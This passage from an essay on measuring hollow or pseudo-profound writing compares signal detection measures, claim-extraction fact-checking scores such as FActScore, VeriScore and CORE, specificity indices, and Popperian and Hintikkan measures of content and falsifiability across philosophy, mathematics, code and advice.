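The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. A negative *c* means that the judge is quick to call passages hollow, and a positive *c* means that the judge is reluctant to. Here are two invented judges, one for philosophy and one for mathematics:

| Field | *H* | *F* | z(*H*) | z(*F*) | d′ | *c* |
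|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | .80 | .40 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Mathematics | .60 | .20 | 0.25 | −0.84 | 1.09 | 0.29 |

The two judges distinguish hollow passages from sound ones equally well, but the philosophy judge flags more of both. This difference in bias can make two equally hollow fields look different. If 20 of 100 passages in each field were hollow, the philosophy judge would report a hollow rate of 48% (16 correct flags and 32 mistaken ones) and the mathematics judge 28% (12 and 16).

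Subtracting one average rating from another, as the receptivity studies do, does not remove bias. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, illustrate bias with Higham's experience of marking essays. He was used to an average of about 70% in Canada, and after moving to Britain he re-marked his first batch, aiming for about 62%. He attached a lower mark to each level of quality, though his opinion of the essays was the same.

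They then modeled readers who rate true and fake news from 1 to 7. The two bell curves stayed one standard deviation apart, so discrimination never changed. When the readers used the whole scale, the average ratings of true and fake news differed by 0.997. When they gave mostly 1s and 7s, the difference was 2.180. A researcher who relied on difference scores would think the second group discriminated more than twice as well.

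Higham and colleagues recommend treating every point on the scale as a possible cutoff. For their news items, a researcher first counts only a rating of 7 as "true", then a 6 or 7, and so on, each time finding the share of true items and the share of fake items counted as "true". Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for one who guesses. In their model, this area varied by only 0.019 as the readers' habits changed.

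The choice of measure can also reverse a practical conclusion. An experiment with *Bad News*, a game meant to teach players to recognize fake news, found that the gap between players' ratings of true and fake headlines grew after they played. Higham and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the area under the curve was .82 before the game and .83 after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The players had become more skeptical of headlines in general.

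Signal detection measures also have limits. If a judge catches all ten hollow passages in a test, z(*H*) is infinite, so researchers usually adjust the counts slightly. If the bell curves differ in width, d′ changes with the cutoff. And d′ depends on the passages as well as the judge, so a low value for physics may mean only that the researcher chose difficult examples.

### From readers to texts

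The receptivity studies average each reader's ratings to score the reader. Averaging each statement's ratings across readers can instead score the statement. In the Swedish data, the seven nonsense sentences have averages from 2.42 to 3.04 on the six-point scale, and the seven genuine ones from 3.74 to 4.55. Such averages are a usable measure of apparent depth, provided that the same people rate texts from every field.

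Psychologists' published reliability figures do not apply when the goal is to score texts. The original ten sentences have a Cronbach's alpha of .82, which means they rank readers fairly consistently, but a high alpha does not guarantee that readers rank the texts consistently.

A larger problem is that the scale's items are much cruder than anything a current language model writes. They are single sentences made of random buzzwords, with no context or content. A model's hollow answer is likely to be fluent and relevant, and to include several true statements. Someone who laughs at "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" might still accept the invented proof about bounded sequences. (Researchers have also given the scale to language models, but that tests them only as readers.) Researchers also don't know in advance which of a model's passages are hollow, so they cannot calculate *H* or *F*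 until someone has checked the passages for content.

A harder test could adapt the method that Evans and colleagues used on physical laws. A researcher could take a competent passage from each field and remove its content while keeping its style, for example by replacing the key step of a textbook proof with a restatement of the theorem. Readers would then judge a mixture of intact and emptied passages. The researcher would know which were which, and a dislike of a field's vocabulary would not help readers tell them apart.

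## Counting claims and scoring their specificity

Readers' ratings show how deep a passage seems, so measuring how much it says requires a different method. Fact-checkers have developed one that works on long texts, to find errors in the output of language models. They break a text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each make a single assertion and make sense on their own, and check each one. The number of claims also gives a rough idea of how much a passage says for its length.

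### From sentences to claims

Here is an invented passage: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. She later won two Nobel Prizes. What a life! Curie was a Nobel laureate twice over." The first sentence contains two claims, one about Warsaw and one about Paris. In the second, "she" has to become "Marie Curie" so that the claim makes sense alone. "What a life!" contains no checkable claim, so it is left out. The last sentence repeats the second, so the two count as one claim. That leaves three claims to score as true or false.

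Real text is harder to divide because there is no clear point at which to stop, as Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" gives one claim per state, but one could also extract "California exists". Claims can also lose necessary context when they are extracted. If John Smith defends regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might mark it false after finding that he opposes regulation of health care.

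Splitting can also create duplicates. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won two trophies. A system that attaches the club to each trophy counts four pieces of information, although the sentence contains only three.

### Sentences with no checkable claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this procedure into a score for language models. For an answer *y*, they calculate

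f(*y*) = (claims in *y* that a reference source supports) / (all claims in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues requested biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Its sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% mixed supported claims with unsupported ones, which judging whole sentences would have hidden.

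FActScore's formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that all claims matter equally. Biographies meet these conditions fairly well, but philosophy and advice often don't. FActScore also turns every sentence into claims, including opinions and comparisons.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extract only verifiable claims, which describe an event or state in the real world. Their system, VeriScore, ignores advice, fiction and opinion. It also penalizes answers that say too little. If an answer has *n* claims and a search engine turns up support for *S* of them, then

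precision *P* = *S* / *n*

recall *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F₁@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*K* is the median number of claims in answers of the same kind. If *K* is 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, for a score of 0.4. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026). It is less reliable for comparing fields because *K* comes from the answers themselves. In a field where most answers contain few claims, *K* is low, so an answer with few claims can still have perfect recall.

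Claimify, the system that Metropolitansky and Larson built, handles empty sentences more explicitly. It labels a sentence "No verifiable claims" if it finds nothing to check. If a sentence is ambiguous and readers would probably not agree on its meaning, Claimify labels it "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with five other methods on a collection of 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, after three people had marked which sentences contained factual claims. Two of the five only classify sentences. The other three extract claims, as Claimify does, and these are the results for all four extractors:

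| Method | Claims extracted | Sentences with claims that it caught | Sentences without claims that it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 99.6% | 2.7% |

SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without claims, and they extracted something from nearly all of them.

Systems from 2026 still treat such sentences differently. The extractor in *FARCA* (2026) returns an empty list for pure reasoning, mathematical derivations and subjective judgments, while the one in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) must produce at least one fact. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a financial question-answering benchmark, leaves out predictions, opinions and recommendations. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) collects "factual claims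 or actionable points", which suits advice much better.

A sentence that yields an empty list may still have content. *FARCA*'s rule would return nothing for most of the invented proof about bounded sequences, but also nothing for most of a textbook proof of the same theorem. The fact-checking scores leave out sentences that yield no claims, so an answer with nine such sentences and one true claim has a precision of 100%. A study of pseudo-profundity should therefore keep these sentences and record why each one yielded no claims.

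### Three measures of content

A few simple measures can turn a list of claims into an estimate of delivered content. Let *W* be the number of words in the whole passage, including the sentences that yielded no claims, and let *D* be the set of distinct claims left after merging. Let *s*(*c*) be the specificity of claim *c*, τ a chosen threshold, and *T* the set of truisms. Then

claim density = 100 × |*D*| / *W*

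specific share = |{*c* in *D* : *s*(*c*) ≥ τ}| / |*D*|

truism survival = |*D* without *T*| / |*D*|

Claim density is the number of distinct claims per 100 words. The specific share is the proportion of claims that reach the threshold, and truism survival is the proportion that remain after a judge removes the truisms.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, demonstrate what happens when a score ignores truisms and repetition. They trained the language model Mistral to write biographies full of obvious facts, or biographies that kept repeating easy ones. Both kinds beat its ordinary biographies on FActScore:

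| Mistral's biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% by writing obvious facts.

CORE, the correction in the last column, starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". For each claim *c*, a model estimates how likely the claim is to be true given each statement *h* on the list. The weight of the claim is

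*w*(*c*) = min over *h* of −log *p*(*c* | *h*)

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely given one of these statements has a weight of at most 0.01. If none of them makes a claim more than 5% likely, its weight is at least 3. CORE then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another.

The correction may penalize some fields more than others. When Jiang and colleagues applied it to SAFE's scores, the score for ordinary biographies fell only from 61.7% to 61.3%, but the score for ordinary medical answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. The medical answers may really have contained more truisms, or the list of obvious statements may have caught a larger share of them. Comparing philosophy with advice would involve the same uncertainty, because each field needs its own list.

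### How to score specificity

Specificity is how narrowly a claim fixes its subject, quantity, conditions or action. One way to score it is to train a model on sentences that people have already rated. Cao, Metzger and Zafarani (2026), in *Fake News Theories*, use privacy policies from 100 websites, in which people rated each sentence from 1 (extremely clear) to 5 (extremely vague). They average each sentence's ratings and fine-tune a language model to predict vagueness in news articles. This takes little compute to run, but wording that counts as vague in a privacy policy may be precise elsewhere. For example, the word "some" is evasive in "we may share some of your data" but exact in "some even number is prime".

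A language model can also follow a written rubric. *ElementCheck* (2026), a fact-checking system, instructs a model to write specific claims, meaning ones that include "concrete entities, numbers, dates, or facts". Used for scoring, that definition would work for news but would give little credit to a precise moral principle. A rubric that fits more fields could award one point each for an identifiable subject, a quantity, stated conditions, and a definite action or event, giving each claim a score from 0 to 4.

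*TriQua* instead represents "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" as a basic fact with two qualifiers, the date and the exclusion. If only the date is wrong, the other two parts still earn credit. The number of qualifiers could also be a rough measure of specificity, although a writer could inflate it with irrelevant details.

### The cheap talk index

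Researchers in finance have already scored specificity on a large scale. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*, look for empty climate promises in companies' annual reports. Their language model, ClimateBERT, identifies climate commitments and labels each one specific or non-specific. The cheap talk index is

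CTI = (non-specific commitments) / (all commitments)

A report with 40 commitments, 26 of them non-specific, has an index of 0.65.

The study covers 14,584 reports from 1,543 companies between 2010 and 2020. In a summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues report that climate commitments grew by nearly 20% over that period and cheap talk by almost 80%. Among financial companies, commitments grew by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

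Bingler and colleagues give further estimates in their slides, adjusted for each company's country and for its sector in each year. Companies that the investor initiative Climate Action 100+ had targeted for engagement had an index about 0.06 lower than others, or 0.04 lower after also adjusting for company finances. Companies that supported the TCFD, a set of voluntary disclosure recommendations, had an index between 0.03 and 0.04 higher. From 2017 to 2020, companies with a higher index also increased their total emissions more, which suggests that the index reflects more than writing style. This relationship did not appear over the whole period from 2010 to 2020, so the evidence is mixed.

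The index compares promises only with other promises, and its estimates compare companies within the same sector. A study of four fields would have neither advantage. It also could not use the classifier unchanged, because Bingler and colleagues describe specific commitments as "numerical and quantifiable", which would exclude most good philosophy. ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-specificity* also warns that the classifier was trained on paragraphs and may not perform well on sentences, let alone on atomic claims.

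### Two passages taken apart

The three measures are easier to judge on complete examples. Each of these invented passages has exactly 60 words. The philosophical one condenses Thomas Reid's objection to John Locke's theory of personal identity.

> Locke made memory necessary and sufficient for being the same person. A general could remember being a young officer but not being a schoolboy, although the officer remembered being that schoolboy. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible, so Locke was wrong.

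> Leaving a job is a big decision, so take it seriously. Save six months of expenses before you resign. Research shows that 73% of people who quit without savings regret it within a year. Do what feels right for you, because only you know what you want. Whatever you choose, this is an important decision, and it deserves careful thought.

The general is hypothetical, so the sentence about him contains no claim of its own, but it provides context for the claims that follow. Specificity is the rubric score out of 4.

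| Philosophical claim | Specificity | Truism |
|---|---|---|
| P1. Locke held that remembering being an earlier person is necessary for being that person. | 2 | No |
| P2. Locke held that remembering being an earlier person is sufficient for being that person. | 2 | No |
| P3. On Locke's view, a general who remembers being the officer is the officer. | 2 | No |
| P4. On Locke's view, an officer who remembers being the boy is the boy. | 2 | No |
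| P5. On Locke's view, a general who does not remember being the boy is not the boy. | 2 | No |
| P6. If the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, the general is the boy. | 2 | Yes |
| P7. Locke's view is wrong. | 1 | No |

P1 to P6 each get a point for their subject and another for stating conditions. P7 has only a subject.

The advice contains eight claims before merging. Two of them, that the decision is important and that it deserves careful thought, are in the last sentence and merge with A1 and A2.

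| Advice claim | Specificity | Truism |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Leaving a job is a big decision. | 1 | Yes |
| A2. You should take the decision to leave a job seriously. | 1 | Yes |
| A3. You should save six months of expenses before resigning. | 4 | No |
| A4. Research shows that 73% of people who quit without savings regret it within a year. | 4 | No |
| A5. You should do what feels right for you. | 0 | Yes |
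| A6. Only you know what you want. | 1 | Yes |

With a threshold of 2 for specificity, the results are:

| Measure | Philosophy | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claims before merging | 7 | 8 |
| Distinct claims | 7 | 6 |
| Distinct claims per 100 words | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Specific share | 6 of 7 (86%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Truism survival | 6 of 7 (86%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Share of claims containing a number | 0 of 7 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

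The two passages have similar claim densities, although most of the advice is filler. The share of specific claims separates them clearly, but only if the rubric gives credit for conditions. If "specific" meant "contains a number", the advice would score higher.

Removing truisms also does some harm to the philosophy. Nobody would dispute P6, but the argument depends on it, because without it nothing is wrong with what Locke says about the general. CORE's rule against keeping a claim that follows from another would do more harm. P3 and P4 follow from P2, and P5 follows from P1, so applying the rule strictly could keep at most five of the seven claims. Deductive arguments consist largely of claims that follow from earlier ones, so treating those claims as repetition will make sound arguments look padded.

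### How finely to split

Some of these counts could easily have been different. *AgenticFinBench* extracts source attributions separately. If "Research shows" were likewise counted as a separate claim from the 73%, the advice would have seven distinct claims and a density of 11.7, the same as the philosophy.

Hu, Long and Wang (2025) examined how the choice of method for splitting an answer into claims affects fact-checking in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. They applied three splitting methods to 184 ChatGPT answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer was accurate. They scored its judgments by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported answers, so guessing would score 50%.

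| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 1.00 | 65.3% |
| VeriScore | 5.05 | 67.3% |
| Wice | 5.41 | 64.4% |
| FActScore | 8.69 | 57.9% |

FActScore's method found 72% more claims than VeriScore's in the same answers, and the verdicts based on them were less accurate. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which short claims are easier to check, but each additional claim is another chance to lose context or retrieve misleading evidence. When they had a model find and correct errors in FActScore's splits, accuracy rose to 67.0%.

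One of their examples, an answer about a Russian fighter jet, ends with a sentence about how the jet's success will depend on "a variety of factors", including its performance in combat. FActScore's method counts that sentence as three claims, whereas VeriScore's leaves it out. A researcher studying pseudo-profundity would want to flag the sentence because it conveys almost no information, but neither method does.

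Removing duplicate claims makes the choice of splitting method matter less. *DnDScore* (2024) applied CORE to claims from several splitting methods, and each method had an average of 19 to 25 claims left. The model that does the splitting also matters. *Peerify* (2026) extracted claims from reviews of scientific papers and compared models on F1, which combines the share of the right claims that a model finds with the share of its claims that are right. The small model it adopted scored 0.71 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.92, mostly because GPT-5-mini missed fewer claims. The small model would therefore make the same reviews look less dense in claims.

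Claim extraction can be very reliable on suitable text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found only one that misrepresented the original answer. But those were answers to questions about people, science and geography, and they are much easier to divide into facts than an argument is.

### Why density differs between fields

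Claim density can differ greatly between texts that are equally good. Song and colleagues ran VeriScore on GPT-4's responses to several kinds of prompt and counted the verifiable claims per sentence:

| Kind of response | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Creative stories | 0.03 |
| Replies to prompts that users had shared online | 0.92 |
| Explanations for laypeople | 1.71 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
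| Continuations of nonfiction books | 2.31 |

A story can contain almost no verifiable claims without being hollow. Claim counts also differ across the four fields for reasons unrelated to hollowness. "Let *n* be an even number" makes no claim about the world, but a proof may depend on it. In philosophy, much of the content is in how the claims support each other, which a list of separate claims leaves out. A line of code such as `total = total + price` is an instruction rather than a claim. Someone could describe the whole program and count the claims in the description, but the count would depend on how detailed the description was.

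Some extractors add to these differences by using different rules for different kinds of text. *MedSNIP* (2026), a medical fact-checking benchmark, splits a consumer health answer listing three side effects into three claims. In descriptions of clinical cases, it usually makes one claim per sentence and keeps a chain of causes together. Both rules are sensible, because a chain of causes makes little sense in pieces, but a comparison of claim density between the two kinds of text would mostly measure the difference in rules.

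It is therefore safer to compare a passage's density with that of reference texts from its own field. If competent proofs average six claims per 100 words and competent advice averages twelve, a density of six is normal for a proof and low for advice.

### Specific but invented

A writer can raise the specific share by inventing details. The 73% in the advice has no source, yet A4 gets the highest possible specificity score and remains after truisms are removed. VeriScore's rules would make this worse because they exclude advice and opinion. They would remove the useful instruction to save six months of expenses, and A4 would probably be the only claim left.

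Specificity scores therefore need a truth check. The advice has two specific claims that are not truisms, or 3.3 per 100 words. Without the invented statistic, it has one, or 1.7 per 100 words. The cheap talk index has no such check, so a company can lower its index by announcing precise targets it never intends to meet.

Checking claims against a search engine is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), VeriScore makes about 60 model calls and searches and takes about 100 seconds to check an average answer of 14 sentences. The evidence also has to match the individual claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into smaller ones improved fact-checking when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when they all shared the original claim's evidence.

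A search can show that nobody has published the 73% figure and confirm what Locke wrote about memory, but it cannot settle whether Locke was wrong. For P7, a judge has to check whether the conclusion follows from the other claims, so the judge needs the whole argument rather than a list of its parts.

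## Scoring what a claim rules out

Although no search engine can settle whether Locke was wrong about memory, the claim that he was has content because anyone who accepts it must reject something else. Karl Popper (1959) built a theory of science on this idea in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, arguing that the more a theory rules out, the more information it gives about the world. A researcher could therefore measure a claim's content by asking what it rules out.

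### Popper's content measure

Popper's simplest measure of a claim's content is

Ct(*a*) = 1 − p(*a*)

where p(*a*) is the probability of claim *a* before anyone has evidence for it. Suppose that in some town it rains on 40% of April days, that it rains in the afternoon on 20%, and that more than 10 mm falls in the afternoon on 4%. Three forecasts for an April day then score as follows:

| Forecast | p | Ct | Bits |
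|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain tomorrow. | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| It will rain tomorrow afternoon. | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.32 |
| More than 10 mm of rain will fall tomorrow afternoon. | 0.04 | 0.96 | 4.64 |

The last column is a second measure, −log₂ p(*a*). It separates precise claims better, because their Ct values are all close to 1. A forecast with a probability of 0.0004 has a Ct of 0.9996, barely above the third forecast, but it has 6.6 more bits. CORE weights biographical claims with the same formula in a different logarithm base, using the claim's probability given facts that hold for almost anyone.

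"It will rain or it won't" has a probability of 1 and a content of 0. A forecast of heavy rain keeps its high content score even if the day turns out dry. This suits a study of pseudo-profundity, which counts false claims separately from hollow ones.

The probabilities in the table come from weather records, but no such records exist for claims about the self. Popper saw no way to give content a numerical value, other than 0 or 1, outside games of chance and statistical theories. Some claims can still be compared without numbers. Afternoon rain implies rain, so a forecast of afternoon rain says at least as much as a forecast of rain, whatever the weather records show. A philosophical thesis and a medical claim usually don't imply each other, so this method cannot rank them.

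Popper argued that all general laws have a probability of zero, which would give "All swans are white" and Newton's law of gravitation the same content of 1. *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) argues that this undermines his use of content to define degrees of testability. An instruction such as "Save six months of expenses before you resign" is neither true nor false, so it has no probability.

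### Theorems and contradictions

The measure fails in mathematics. A theorem holds in every possible situation where its axioms hold, so its probability given the axioms is 1 and its content is 0. The theorem that every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence gets the same score as "1 = 1".

A contradiction has a probability of 0, so its content is 1, the maximum, and its score in bits is infinite. Philosophers call this the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox, after Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, who accepted the result in 1952 and wrote that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". This matters for pseudo-profundity because hollow writing often comes close to contradiction. In the invented paragraph on the self, the self is "neither a thing nor the absence of a thing", which is a contradiction if taken literally and would therefore score higher than any weather forecast.

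The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes a repair by Luciano Floridi, who requires information to be true. He scores a true statement by its distance Θ from a perfectly accurate description of the situation:

ι = 1 − Θ²

Contradictions and logical truths both lie at the maximum distance of 1, on opposite sides, so both score 0. This removes the paradox, but theorems still score 0. It also means that false statements carry no information, although a false statement can be more helpful than a true one. If exactly 200 guests will attend a party, hearing "201" helps a caterer more than hearing "between 100 and 200". A study of hollowness could keep Popper's more generous treatment of false claims and exclude passages that contradict themselves.

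### Surface and depth information

The zero score for theorems is part of a wider problem. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out only what its premises together already rule out, so deduction never adds content. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction" because it seems to make logic and mathematics pointless.

Hintikka answered by distinguishing two kinds of information. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, he explains that some of the alternatives a statement excludes still seem possible until someone reasons about them. Surface information counts these alternatives as open, while depth information leaves them out from the start.

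Suppose someone says that every number on a list has a smaller number on the same list. A list of five numbers may look possible at first, but one of the five would have to be the smallest, so the list cannot exist. This reasoning increases the statement's surface information by ruling out a possibility that looked open, but leaves its depth information unchanged because the statement already excluded a five-number list.

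Computing surface information requires listing all the ways the world could be, up to a certain level of complexity, and spreading probability over those that aren't visibly contradictory. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) gives an example with only two individuals and one relation, "less than", that has 2⁵¹² possibilities, a number with 155 digits. Depth information is even harder to compute, because no algorithm can always tell which of the remaining possibilities contain hidden contradictions.

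Hintikka's distinction also treats some difficult deductions as uninformative. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, point out that surface and depth information coincide in propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "if". Every propositional deduction would therefore be uninformative, even though checking one can take an impractical amount of computation. They instead measure how far a deduction depends on temporary assumptions that the premises do not contain. Concluding that the street is wet from "it rained" and "if it rained, the street is wet" needs no such assumption. If we know only that it rained or the sprinkler ran, and that either would wet the street, we have to assume each possibility in turn to reach the same conclusion, which makes the deduction one level deeper. D'Agostino and Larese (2023)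 extend the approach to the richer logic that Hintikka studied.

A related measure is how far a statement lies from a stated set of premises. In *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026), adding premises can never increase this depth, so the premises have to be explicit. In the invented proof about bounded sequences, for example, stating that the terms "must accumulate" makes the theorem itself a premise, which reduces its depth to zero.

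These measures describe a theorem or an inference, but a textbook proof and a hollow proof can end in the same theorem. Programs raise the same difficulty. *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) notes that the answer to a database query already follows from the database, yet "we compute to gain information we did not have". A judge scoring a passage needs to know what the passage itself contributes.

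### An equivalent for each field

One proposal keeps Popper's idea of exclusion but changes what a passage has to exclude:

| Kind of text | What it should rule out | Rules something out | Rules out little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical claims in any field | An observation | "More than 10 mm of rain will fall tomorrow afternoon" | "It may rain" |
| Mathematics | A similar but false theorem, by a step that would fail for it | The textbook proof that halves intervals | "They must accumulate" |
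| Code | A faulty program, by an input that exposes it | A test that a transfer of 500 from a balance of 100 fails | A test that only checks that the program returns a value |
| Philosophy | A rival position, or a view that faces a counterexample | Reid's general, who cannot remember being a boy | "We are had by the having" |
| Advice | An action the reader might otherwise take | "Save six months of expenses before you resign" | "The right choice is the one that aligns with your values" |

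The substitution test showed that the invented proof reads just as well for fractions alone, where the theorem is false. The halving in the textbook proof also works for fractions, but the last step fails because it requires the shrinking intervals to close in on a number in the system, and that number may not be a fraction. For code, the corresponding fault is a specification so weak that almost any program meets it.

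The equivalences in the table are only proposed, and nothing yet shows that one excluded action should count as much as one failing step. Converting the counts to proportions does not solve this, because a proportion depends on which cases the researcher includes. Suppose a set of tests catches 6 of 10 faulty programs, scoring 60%, and a piece of advice excludes 2 of the 4 options someone was considering, scoring 50%. If the researcher adds ten more faulty programs that crash immediately, the tests catch 16 of 20 and score 80%, though neither the tests nor the advice has changed.

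To remove half of the content from both a proof and a piece of advice, a researcher would already need a unit common to both fields. Halving the content of passages in each field and checking whether the scores fall equally would therefore be a circular test of whether the units match. Only intact and completely emptied passages avoid this problem, because no one has to measure the steps between them.

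The most defensible way to compare passages across fields is by whether they rule out anything that matters, rather than by how much they rule out. This requires a shared standard for what matters. "Take the decision seriously" rules out resigning on the toss of a coin, but few people were considering that. A reasonable rule is to count only alternatives that a competent person might have believed, written or done.

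### Asking judges what would count against a claim

A practical test is to ask several judges, working separately, to name what would count against a claim. Another judge, who does not know who wrote each answer, then decides whether each pair of answers matches. Three judges who read "73% of people who quit without savings regret it within a year" would probably all name a survey that found a very different figure. All three pairs would match, for a score of 3 out of 3. For the advice about values, one judge might mention a thief who values other people's money, another might mention someone who followed their values and regretted it, and the third might write "nothing". None of the pairs would match, for a score of 0.

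Judges can agree by giving vague answers such as "evidence to the contrary", so the researcher should also compare answers about different claims to find out how often they match by chance. If all the judges write "nothing", their agreement is evidence that the claim is empty and should not count as a high score for falsifiability.

Several recent studies score falsifiability or testability automatically, and the most thoroughly validated one scores research proposals. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 200 sets of four machine-learning papers and asked each model for one proposal per set. Every proposal had to include a small experiment, a deciding measurement, and the results that would support and refute its hypothesis. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the proposals in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and chose the same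 winner both times in 950 of 1,200 pairs.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the judge detected damage to the falsifying result. When they obviously damaged that part of 20 proposals, the originals won all 40 comparisons. They then tried subtler damage and harmless rewording. The judge rated every harmless rewording as tied with its original, but it had a net preference of 0.54 for originals over subtly damaged versions, where 0 would mean it could not distinguish damage from rewording. So the judge responds to the substance of the falsifying result, though it misses some defects.

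Falsifiability hardly mattered in comparisons between undamaged proposals. Of 180 audited judgments, only 33 favored either proposal on falsifiability, and falsifiability alone decided one. Wang and colleagues conclude that falsifiability is a minimum standard, which most proposals met. Because the instructions required every proposal to state a falsifying result, these judgments are weak evidence of how often models would provide one unprompted.

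Three computer-science undergraduates checked Gemini's verdicts by judging the same pairs of proposals. Gemini's verdict was stable on 60 of the pairs they judged. A majority of the students chose a winner in 39 of those, and their choice matched Gemini's in 34 (87%). The students agreed much less with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.238 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance). The 87% measures agreement on which proposal was better overall, so it does not validate the falsifiability scores. The students' own falsifiability scores were no higher for winning proposals than for losing ones.

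Other automatic scores are easier to fool. In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026), GPT-4o rated hypotheses from several systems for falsifiability, and every system averaged between 7.7 and 7.9 out of 10. The paper attributes this to a template that required the same fields for every hypothesis. If a template has a field for the expected observation, a system will nearly always fill it in. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) looks for an explicit statement of testability and, if there is none, for words related to terms such as "experiment", "comparison" and "model". By that rule, "Love is the experiment that never ends" could count as testable. In *SciNets* (2026), the model that writes the hypotheses also scores their testability, and the paper warns against treating its scores as expert judgments.

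*HypoKG* (2026) had two model judges score 13,200 biomedical hypotheses. Their ratings of experimental testability correlated at 0.839, the highest of any criterion, compared with 0.668 for whether a hypothesis claimed no more than its evidence supported. Agreement between models is only a partial check, because both may respond to the same phrases.

Model judges agree with experts in some studies but not others. *HypER* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.08 between expert and model ratings of feasibility, a related quality that *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) defines partly as being "measurable" and "testable". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan experiments, found more agreement on what it calls predictive reasoning. The model judge's rankings correlated with those of two experts at 0.86 and 0.92 when scores were averaged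 for each AI system. The correlations were lower for individual pieces of reasoning, at 0.59 and 0.72, but the two experts' agreement with each other was similar, at 0.65. The figures for individual pieces are the relevant ones here because a hollow rate depends on a verdict for each passage.

All of these checks compare scores or preferences. Two judges can both give a hypothesis 8 out of 10 for testability while imagining different experiments, so checking whether their falsifiers match is a stricter test.

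### Good claims that no observation could refute

A serious objection to scoring falsifiability is that a lot of good philosophy would fail. No experiment could refute the thesis that numbers exist independently of human minds. Definitions would fail too, since "a prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide" makes no prediction about the world. So would some plain factual claims, such as "somewhere there is a compound that cures cancer". No observation could refute that claim, because however many compounds are tested without success, another might work.

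Popper accepted the premise of this objection. He thought that some theories, such as determinism and the idealist thesis that "the world is my dream", were both irrefutable and false. He argued that we can still judge such a theory by asking whether it solves the problem it is meant to solve, does so better than its rivals, or merely moves the difficulty elsewhere. In the 1959 preface to his book, he described the method of all rational discussion as "stating one's problem clearly and of examining its various proposed solutions critically".

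This supports scoring a philosophical claim by the rival views and counterexamples it rules out, rather than by observations. The definition of a prime excludes 9 and also 1, which some earlier mathematicians counted as prime. The thesis about numbers excludes the view that people invented them. Philosophy that reaches no conclusion can pass too. Plato's *Laches* ends without a definition of courage, but in it Socrates rejects the proposal that courage is endurance because some endurance is foolish.

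Anyone can produce a rival claim by inserting "not", so the judge should require a rival that somebody could hold for a reason. As with the negation test, "We do not have a self" passes and "we are had by the having" fails. Even the first half gets little credit, because the paragraph gives no reason to prefer its view to the ordinary one.

The reply is weaker for philosophy that tries to change what readers notice, such as a close description of what boredom feels like. Such a description's value may lie in whether readers recognize the experience, which they may do even if they can't name anything it rules out. A study could put these passages in a separate category instead of counting them as hollow.

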